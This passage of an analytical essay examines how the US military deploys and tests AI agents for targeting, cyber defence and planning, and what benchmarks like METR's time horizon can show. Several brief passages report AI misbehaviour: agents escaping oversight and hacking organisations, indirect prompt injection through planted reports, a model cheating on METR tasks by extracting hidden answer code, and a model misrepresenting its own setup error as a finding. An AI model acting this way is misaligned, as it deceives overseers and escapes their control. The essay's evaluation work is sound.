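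The choice of cases is also a problem. Kuo cites a 2006 review in which Adam Grissom found that scholars usually counted a reform as an innovation only if it made a force more effective. Rosen looked for bad innovations in the American military and reported "no clear-cut cases", though the tank destroyer force looks like one. Researchers who study only successes can learn what successful forces had in common, but not whether unsuccessful forces had the same features.

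Forces also dropped many projects for good reasons, and few people now write about them. Moffett backed rigid airships as well as carriers. The Navy's Akron and Macon could launch and recover small aeroplanes in flight, but Moffett died when Akron crashed in April 1933. Macon was lost in 1935, and the Navy built no more rigid airships. Britain built large concrete mirrors on its coast to focus the sound of approaching aircraft, which listeners could hear at roughly 20 miles in good conditions. A bomber flying at 240 mph covers that distance in five minutes, and the RAF gave up the mirrors once radar worked. Airships and sound mirrors had determined supporters, working prototypes and a real military problem to solve, just as carriers and radar did. Any estimate of how often early support for a new weapon proves justified has to include them.

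## What have militaries concluded from using AI agents?

In 1930 an open-minded officer could not have known that aircraft carriers would outlast rigid airships. Officers judging AI agents are in much the same position, although they can watch agents in actual use. The United States already uses them in offices, on computer networks and in command centres. Most of the public evidence comes from its Department of Defense, which President Trump rebranded the Department of War in 2025.

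### What the Pentagon has put into use

GenAI.mil is a website where the Department's staff can use commercial AI models for sensitive but unclassified work. The Department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and intends it for more than 3 million service members, civilians and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026.

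Cameron Stanley, the Department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, described the results so far in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), prepared for a House subcommittee that May. The platform had more than 1.2 million users, and the Department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through it. These numbers are large for five months, but they partly reflect compliance, because the Pentagon mandated the platform's use, as Collins (2026) notes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force*. Stanley counted a little over 30,000 people trained, about one for every 40 users. His examples of agents were tools that search federal law or give guidance on the law of armed conflict. These sound more like tools for answering questions than agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

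Agent Network, which the Department announced in June 2026, is more ambitious. The Department said in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The agents do not choose or strike targets themselves. Stanley's office runs the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. It uses software from Palantir, a large defence contractor, and from Lumbra, a newer firm led by military veterans.

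The Department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout, but did not describe the tests or set a standard for passing them. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concern about how much power agents would have and who would govern them. Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" due to give their first demonstrations in July. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote that the Department had missed that deadline and had said nothing publicly about the projects' status.

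In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, at first with nearly a dozen people, to build agents for a handful of jobs on the Army's networks. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, a unit normally made up of human network defenders. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described to an Army conference how the agents are trained and put to work (Lawrence 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The task force trains each agent and has it work in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. People check its work and retrain it before letting it work on the Army's real network, and they loosen the limits on what it may do as it improves.

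Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", speaking after incidents in which agents from leading AI companies had escaped human oversight and hacked other organisations. That record covers only about six months of agents doing narrow jobs, so it is weak evidence about agents with more freedom. Loosening the limits in stages should at least expose a problem while the damage is still small.

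The Army also wants agents that act against intruders automatically. Under Project Griffin, it narrowed more than 100 industry submissions to two. An Army official acknowledged that attackers could target the agents themselves and said "we need help in implementing agents securely" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*).

### The war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, gave officials evidence from combat. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar, ship and aircraft tracks, and intelligence reports. It uses AI to pick out possible targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video.

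According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign, more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Stanley told Congress that the Department had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. "The question now is not whether it works," he wrote, but how to extend it to more than three million users.

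These figures are good evidence of speed and volume. Stanley gave no count of wrong or missed targets, and he had no comparable campaign without AI to measure against. Maven also combines several technologies, so its success doesn't show how much the language model contributed. The campaign ended before the Department announced Agent Network. Stanley gave much of the credit to method, writing that the best image-recognition models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" and that the breakthrough came when engineers sat with analysts and built the software around their decisions.

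Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each check took ten minutes, the command would need seven people checking around the clock, which a large headquarters could easily provide. The pace alone does not prove that checks were careless. To judge the checks, we would need to know how many people did them, how long they took and how often they rejected a target, and neither Stanley nor Kane and Chaudhry report this. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but stresses that analysts must know when to question the AI.

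Some of the gains outside targeting are easier to verify. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data scientists on its operations floor and asked for a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 apps in two weeks, according to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One tool read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that affected bases or overflight rights. Another summarised the previous day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, which used to take a team of four or five people hours. Anyone can compare such a summary with the flight records. Some of the prototypes are still in use.

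Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the campaign (Seck 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). His impression is useful evidence, but it is much harder to check than a list of late flights.

The Department meanwhile disagreed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the model it was using, over who sets the limits on use. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Department demanded the right to any lawful use. At about the time the war began, the Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products. On 1 May it raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In late August a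 federal judge ruled the designation "illegal and baseless". The dispute also affects the value of the combat evidence, because experience with Claude does not show how well another company's model would do the same work.

### Comparing AI tools with human staff

In 2025 the US Air Force ran controlled comparisons in three Las Vegas experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Air Force planners have divided battle management into separate decisions, and each experiment tested software for one of them. Companies and a team of military programmers had about two weeks to build tools, working beside the air battle managers who would use them.

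| Experiment | Decision tested | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible against a target or other object | Decisions seven times as fast with the tools | Three times as many valid options, errors on a par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapons best suit a target | Recommendations 16 times as fast, and 30 times as many | Errors on a par with people's, one tool about 70% valid |
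| DASH-3, September 2025 | Which course of action to take, including supporting forces | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

Most of these figures come from Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and her later accounts, which she wrote for the Air Force's public affairs staff. In DASH-1 the battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. This gave the Air Force a baseline, but some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first scenario.

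In DASH-2, six companies and the military team worked on matching weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes final demonstrations that compared people alone with people using the tools. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that correcting a single algorithm would have raised one tool's validity from about 70 per cent to over 90.

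Major General Robert Claude described DASH-2 less favourably. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He concluded that people would have to check every plan for the foreseeable future.

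Checking takes up much of the time saved. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, ten plans take a little over ten minutes, against 16 minutes for the staff's three. The staff still gets more plans to choose from, and sooner, but the time per plan falls about fivefold. With 300 options per problem, nobody could check them all, and the tool's value would depend on whether it ranked the good ones first. Claude's criticism is compatible with Ohlund's statement that the software's error rates matched people's, since the human plans contained errors too.

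Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH-3, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations (facts or answers that a model makes up).

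Ohlund then gave many qualifications in an interview, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts of it under stress, while "the computer does not forget". The company with the best tool had also reworked the briefing beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance into a form its software could use.

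The comparison therefore favoured the machine in some ways. It also compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. But staffs in a real war would also be tired, hurried and facing unfamiliar problems, so their poor results in Las Vegas may be a fair guide to how they would perform. The experiment is least informative about weather, which had caused errors in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include it, and organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

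In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three kinds of tool in a larger experiment, MASH. Software from different companies identified possible actions, matched weapons to them and generated courses of action, while a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one a week earlier, though the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund reported the same trend towards faster decisions in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, but the analysis was still under way and he gave no error rates. Error rates matter more when tools are linked, because one tool's wrong choice becomes the next tool's starting point. If three tools were each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors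 were independent, the chain would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

Companies also cite tests of their own products. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim, linked to a new eBook from the AI company Scale AI, about the Pentagon's Thunderforge programme. Planning teams using agents reportedly finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work at least as good. The summary attributes the test only to a "leading defense research organization". The gain is plausible, and much smaller than the DASH figures, but it remains a sales claim because neither the tester nor the method is identified.

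### What officials have concluded

When officials judge AI, they mix three kinds of claim. Claims about how well a current tool works can go out of date with the next model. Advice on how to use the tools may last longer, because it often depends on how people work. Claims about what machines can ever do cover every future model, so they need much stronger evidence.

Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser on the Army's intelligence staff, made the first kind of claim at an event on 5 November 2026, which the journalist Billy Mitchell (2026) covered in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*. Damchik said automated target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem" because models learned in a fraction of the time analysts had needed to train themselves and each other. But he said automated analysis of intelligence "doesn't exist today", though he accepted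 that AI speeds up research and searches of data. His claims about target recognition and analysis are both about the present, and he could be right about both.

Damchik's explanation was that analysis "is science, but it's also art". He could have meant that current tools make too many errors, or that analysis takes an art only people have, so no future model could automate it. The failure of current tools cannot establish the second claim, and Damchik did not say how he would recognise automated analysis if it arrived. Anyone using his verdict to decide what to buy in 2028 would need to know which he meant.

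Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, spoke at the same event, mostly about method. He wanted AI to take over routine work so that people could concentrate on tasks that need them, and said "it's not a replacement". He went on to say "we're maturing", which suggests that he was describing AI at present rather than all future machines.

General Claude's rule that people must check AI plans is also advice about method, but he based it on how AI performs now. He expected longer development to reduce the errors, which would weaken the reason for his rule. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who came to DASH-3 as a sceptic, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point for people to improve.

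Other conclusions are about organisation. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with agents. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory, who have built a planning tool called COA-GPT, intend to study which skills planners will need once AI does part of their work (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*). In July 2026 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

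### Britain, Ukraine and China

There is much less public evidence on other countries. British operators took part in DASH-3, which the Air Force kept unclassified so that allies could join, but Henley does not report their results separately from the Americans' and Canadians'.

Stanley described two systems that his office built with US European Command to support Ukraine: a registry of weapons, training and logistics, and a shared digital workspace that NATO and the European Union also use. Both help people share information, and he did not describe either as a test of agents. He drew his main lesson from Ukraine's drones. Ukraine makes millions a year, many for less than $1,000, but Stanley thought how quickly it finds problems and fields solutions mattered even more than the low price. That lesson about developing weapons could apply to agents, but the drones are not evidence of how well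 agents perform.

Stanley cited estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150–300 billion in recent decades in the energy and computing power behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal spending in the United States. The comparison leaves out private money, and his statement put American companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. These figures don't show what Chinese officers have learned from using agents.

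### The case for speed

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued to its senior leaders on 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argued for moving quickly. He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and he told commanders to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". In a passage quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

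The strategy turned this into rules. It required the Department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June reinforced the 30-day target and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

Supporters of faster adoption point to the problems that slow adoption has caused. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the Department has historically deployed too little AI. Stanley wrote that the old way of buying technology too often produced systems "that were obsolete upon arrival". This argument is strong for software that companies replace every few months, because nobody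 would still be using the model by the end of a two-year evaluation. Transportation Command's experience also supports it, since staff there found out within days which tools were useful.

However, adoption rates are a poor measure of success when the Department orders people to use a tool, because they would rise just as quickly for a bad tool as for a good one. The strategy also compares two risks without estimating either, so a reader cannot tell how much error Hegseth would accept to save a month.

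On 2 October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The case for caution

Kane and Chaudhry, who make the fullest case for caution, agree with much of this. They call the removal of old barriers "necessary, but insufficient", and object that the Department has expanded its use of AI without expanding its ability to judge it. Testers could examine older military AI once, because it did one task and stayed the same. Generative models change constantly and do many tasks, and a model's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another.

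They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Companies have since replaced those models, and the questions tested what the models had learned in training. The tools in DASH-3 worked from a briefing that the organisers supplied, which makes made-up answers less likely. The risk for an agent searching live intelligence would be somewhere between the two, because it would have documents to work from, but they might be incomplete or wrong.

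Kane and Chaudhry's point about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, does not depend on the benchmark. Precise coordinates and a ranked list look authoritative even when they are wrong. They also think haste could slow adoption, because operators who don't know how a system fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

The June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars and called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not assign this work to any office or direct any money to it.

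The office with the most relevant experience, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, had already shrunk. It oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered cuts to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that he said did not help to deliver the best systems quickly. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that the staff fell from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not reduce safety.

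Opponents of the cuts were more worried. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, stressed in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational tests check whether a weapon will "actually be useful in combat", beyond meeting its technical specifications. It also objected to Hegseth ending the testing office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. In August 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) cited reporting that the testing office's budget would fall by 80 per cent.

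By then GAO, Congress's auditor, had found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, as Hegseth intended. But it also found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

Even a fully staffed test office might not examine Agent Network. By law, the office oversees programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others its director or the secretary designates as major. A software project that grows quickly from a small contract can stay below those thresholds while commanders in several regions come to depend on it. The Department plans to make Maven a formal programme, which could bring closer scrutiny, but has not said whether the test office will evaluate the agents built on Maven.

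## What can present tests show about an AI agent and its successors?

A commander about to rely on an AI agent needs to know whether its test results will hold in service. An official signing a contract for delivery in 2028 needs to know how much better later models will be. Even a fully staffed test office could use a good test to answer the commander's question but could tell the official very little, because the test measures one agent, in one setup, at one time.

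In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) took up the commander's question of how much confidence existing test and evaluation methods could justify. Test and evaluation, which the Pentagon had promised for Agent Network, is the disciplined collection and judging of evidence on whether a system works and is fit to field. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a method, metric or required procedure as a practice if the document showed what it examined and against what standard. They also interviewed a dozen specialists, then worked out what each method assumes about the system under test.

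### Claims, evidence and argument

Engineers set out their reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, which has three parts. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what testers have observed. An argument explains why observations from tests support a claim about the system in service.

In one of the study's command scenarios, an agent maintains the common operating picture for a naval task group, meaning the shared map of ships, aircraft and submarines. It combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, acoustic sensors and allied reports. When it finds a gap, it decides for itself which platform to query, and it remembers what it has learned when one watch hands over to the next.

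Suppose the navy claims that the agent places 95 per cent of vessels within a mile of their true position, and cites sixty successful test watches as evidence. It still has to show why sixty watches in one stretch of water, with one set of sensors, are a guide to next month's watch off another coast. Richard and colleagues think assurance of agents breaks down at this step, in the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. A force can have a clear claim and plenty of honest test data, and still have little reason to expect the same performance at sea.

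### Four groups of assumptions

They found eight assumptions behind established methods and sorted them into four groups, each of which agents weaken.

Specifiability means that testers can describe in advance what the system will receive and do. Testers cannot try every situation, so they sort situations into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test a few from each. This method is harder to apply to the maritime agent because it chooses its own sources, so part of its input does not exist until it runs. If testers add fog, the agent may query different aircraft. A worse picture could then come from the fog or from the agent's choice of aircraft, and the testers would need many more runs to tell which. An enemy can also plant text in a report that the agent reads as an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection, which checking the report's format would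 not catch.

Stability means that the system stays the same from one trial to the next, and from the trial to service. Testers who see sixty successes in sixty independent runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent, because a system that failed more often would probably have failed at least once. But an agent with a memory carries information from one run to the next, so its runs may not be independent. If the sixty runs fell into six groups that each succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only six independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 39 per cent at the same confidence level. Agents can also reinterpret their goals as they work. To an observer, an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence looks like one that has misunderstood the commander.

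Composability means that tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. Suppose the navy adds a second agent that plans patrols from the first agent's picture. Each agent might pass its own tests, yet the planner could treat a guessed position as a confirmed sighting, particularly if the agents exchange summaries in ordinary language and leave out the word "probably".

Supervisability means that a person can act as a real check on a system because they understand it accurately and have enough time and authority to step in. The maritime agent passes on its own inferences along with the observations without marking which is which, so the officer who takes over the watch gets a fuller picture than before but has less idea how far to trust it. Richard and colleagues identify this problem but do not assess ways to solve it, since that would take experiments with officers and agents working together.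 Their results therefore do not show whether people would catch the errors in an agent's targeting options.

These conclusions come from reasoning about published methods. Richard and colleagues did not test any agents, they found their interviewees through personal contacts, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Demanding complete predictability from an agent is also hard to justify, since navies trust human watchkeepers, who remember things, choose their own sources and vary from day to day. But navies have centuries of experience with how watchkeepers fail, and one officer's mistake usually stays on one ship, while copies of an agent could make the same mistake across a fleet. Some of the problems also come from bad design. Developers could require the agent to label its inferences, and testers could check whether it did.

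### Narrower claims, with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable". They name four kinds of narrower claim that they think testers could support if the methods for doing so mature.

- The agent works within a bounded mission envelope. For the maritime agent, this might be a given sea area, a fixed list of sensors and no more than 200 vessels.
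- It reaches its answers by an acceptable route. Testers would grade which sources it queried and how it handled conflicting reports, as well as the final map, because a correct map can come from a lucky guess.
- Software enforces certain limits while the agent runs. A program outside the agent could, for example, block any request that a submarine use active sonar, which would reveal its position.
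- Its results vary by a known amount. Testers would replay the same watch many times and report the spread, so that a commander knew how different two runs could be.

These claims are much less impressive than a promise of reliability, but testers could show if one of them was false, and a commander could see when the agent had moved outside the conditions they cover.

Even narrow claims go out of date. Test organisations normally retest a system when somebody declares a change to it. After a month at sea, the maritime agent would have the same software and version number, but its accumulated memory would be affecting its behaviour. Nothing would trigger a new test, and the records would still describe the agent that had passed. The navy could freeze the memory, but then the agent could not do its job of carrying the picture from one watch to the next.

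Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding an agent as a decision that a force makes repeatedly. They recommend fielding it in stages, monitoring its behaviour in service and remeasuring its baseline. They also want defined conditions under which the evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They borrow from fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where regulators already deal with systems that change or wear out in use.

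A navy might decide, for instance, that its evidence about an agent lapses after ninety days, or sooner if someone connects a new sensor or replaces the model. It could then copy the agent, with its memory, and run the copy through the standard test watches ashore. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models would make some evidence expire almost monthly, so testers would need tests they could rerun in days. Evidence might also lapse in the middle of a campaign, so a sensible rule would reduce what the agent may do until testers caught up, rather than take it away from the commander overnight.

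### The time horizon

A force can use an expiry date to decide when to reassess an agent, but a buyer can't use it to predict how much better the next agent will be. The most widely cited measure of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method, which uses more than a hundred software tasks. METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

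Suppose a model completes nine in ten of the tasks that take people an hour, half of those that take eight hours and one in five of those that take three days. Its time horizon is eight hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, because the hours measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent can run.

The longest horizon of any public model was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling every 4.2 months, which is close enough to 3.6 given that METR changed the tasks along the way.

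The estimate has changed before. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record, which starts with models from 2019, and at about 131 days for models since 2023.

### A two-year purchase

An official who orders an agent in December 2026 for delivery in December 2028 can use these figures to estimate how much the horizon will grow in between. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows over those 24 months by a factor of 2 to the power 24/*d*.

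| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 2,700 hours |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 5.6 | about 48-fold | about 1,300 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold | about 290 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,700 hours is more than sixteen months of one person's work, and 290 hours is about seven weeks. Both numbers come from reasonable readings of the same record, so an official would be wrong to choose either with confidence.

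The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But lengthening a 3.6-month doubling time by 10 per cent cuts two-year growth from about 100-fold to 67-fold, and shortening it by 10 per cent raises growth to 170-fold.

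The horizons were less robust than the trend. An error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler also pointed out that if METR's more able testers took on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too. He could not test for this bias without more data.

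Forecasters who follow AI closely have struggled to predict its progress even a few months ahead. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would have a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this guess already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, although it comes from harder tasks, so that guess may have been more accurate than she thought in March.

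Models are getting harder to measure as they improve. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Later that month METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected the cheating runs and whether it counted them.

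### Why the trend does not forecast military value

A longer horizon is good evidence that agents will do harder work. It is weak evidence about how much they will help a commander.

An agent fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. A programmer can often get around this by running the agent four times and keeping whichever program passes the tests. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 94 per cent of the time. A staff officer with four plans for an attack has no such test, so he would have to judge the plans himself or fight the battle to find out which was right.

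Checkable answers also help developers train models, because developers can automatically reward a model when it succeeds. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. METR has tried to find out by adding tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. But they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

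An agent's ability can differ more between kinds of task than it improves in a year or two. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That ratio has probably changed since, but if it still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of work on a map display. An official who wants an agent to operate an existing command system should test it on that system before relying on results from programming tests.

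OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures on coding agents from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. They therefore succeeded about half the time on research tasks far shorter than METR's 27 hours, although the models and tasks differ.

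Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because his benchmark figures are extrapolated from an index of test scores, and because some of the tasks employees give to agents may be impossible for anyone. The direction, however, agrees with what OpenAI reported. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, even the elevenfold row in the table could be too generous for everyday work.

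Finally, METR's software tasks have no opponent who changes them to make the agent fail. In the maritime scenario, an enemy captain could alter his ship's radar signature, jam a sensor or plant false reports, and would look for new tricks as the agent improved. He might have a better agent of his own by 2028. A navy therefore cannot infer from a hundredfold rise in the time horizon whether its picture of the sea will be more accurate than it is now.

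### Elicitation

A test can also understate what an agent can do. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through tools, instructions and setup. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *SWE-agent*, an experiment on 300 real problems from public software projects. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 per cent of them with an ordinary command line and 18 per cent with commands designed for it, including a file viewer that showed about a hundred lines at a time and an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors.

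The number of solved problems rose by more than half without any change to the model, much as Reeves operated more aircraft from the Langley without changing the ship. Someone who had tested the model only with the command line would have mistaken a limit of the setup for a limit of the model. Likewise, a failed military trial gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, unless the testers made a serious attempt to improve its instructions and tools.

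METR thinks the prompts in its test software may also influence how often models cheat. If so, a military test that used different instructions from those in service might overestimate or underestimate how often an agent would break the limits set for it.

Elicitation can improve the agent a buyer has ordered between contract and delivery, even if nobody replaces the model. New tools can make old test results obsolete, just as a new model can, which gives commanders another reason to treat them as valid for only a limited time.

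### Epoch AI's work test

Elicitation might explain part of the gap between benchmarks and real work, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade each result against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent.

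Epoch AI counts 65 per cent as failure because it would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from an employee. The models may also have met the easier requirements first. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An officer who read only the conclusion of such a report would have been misled by the model's mistake.

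*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reported on six models, including two that had just come out. None met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, a gap that an official choosing by Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores would have missed, because the two roughly tie on it. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a warning to any force that plans to have agents grade other agents' plans.

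These findings are compatible with METR's trend. METR's measure is based on tasks that a model gets right half the time, whereas Epoch AI asks whether people could stop checking the work. A model can improve quickly on METR's measure for a long time before it passes Epoch AI's test. At 82 per cent, Fable 5.2 still misses roughly one requirement in five, and somebody has to check the whole piece to find the ones it missed.

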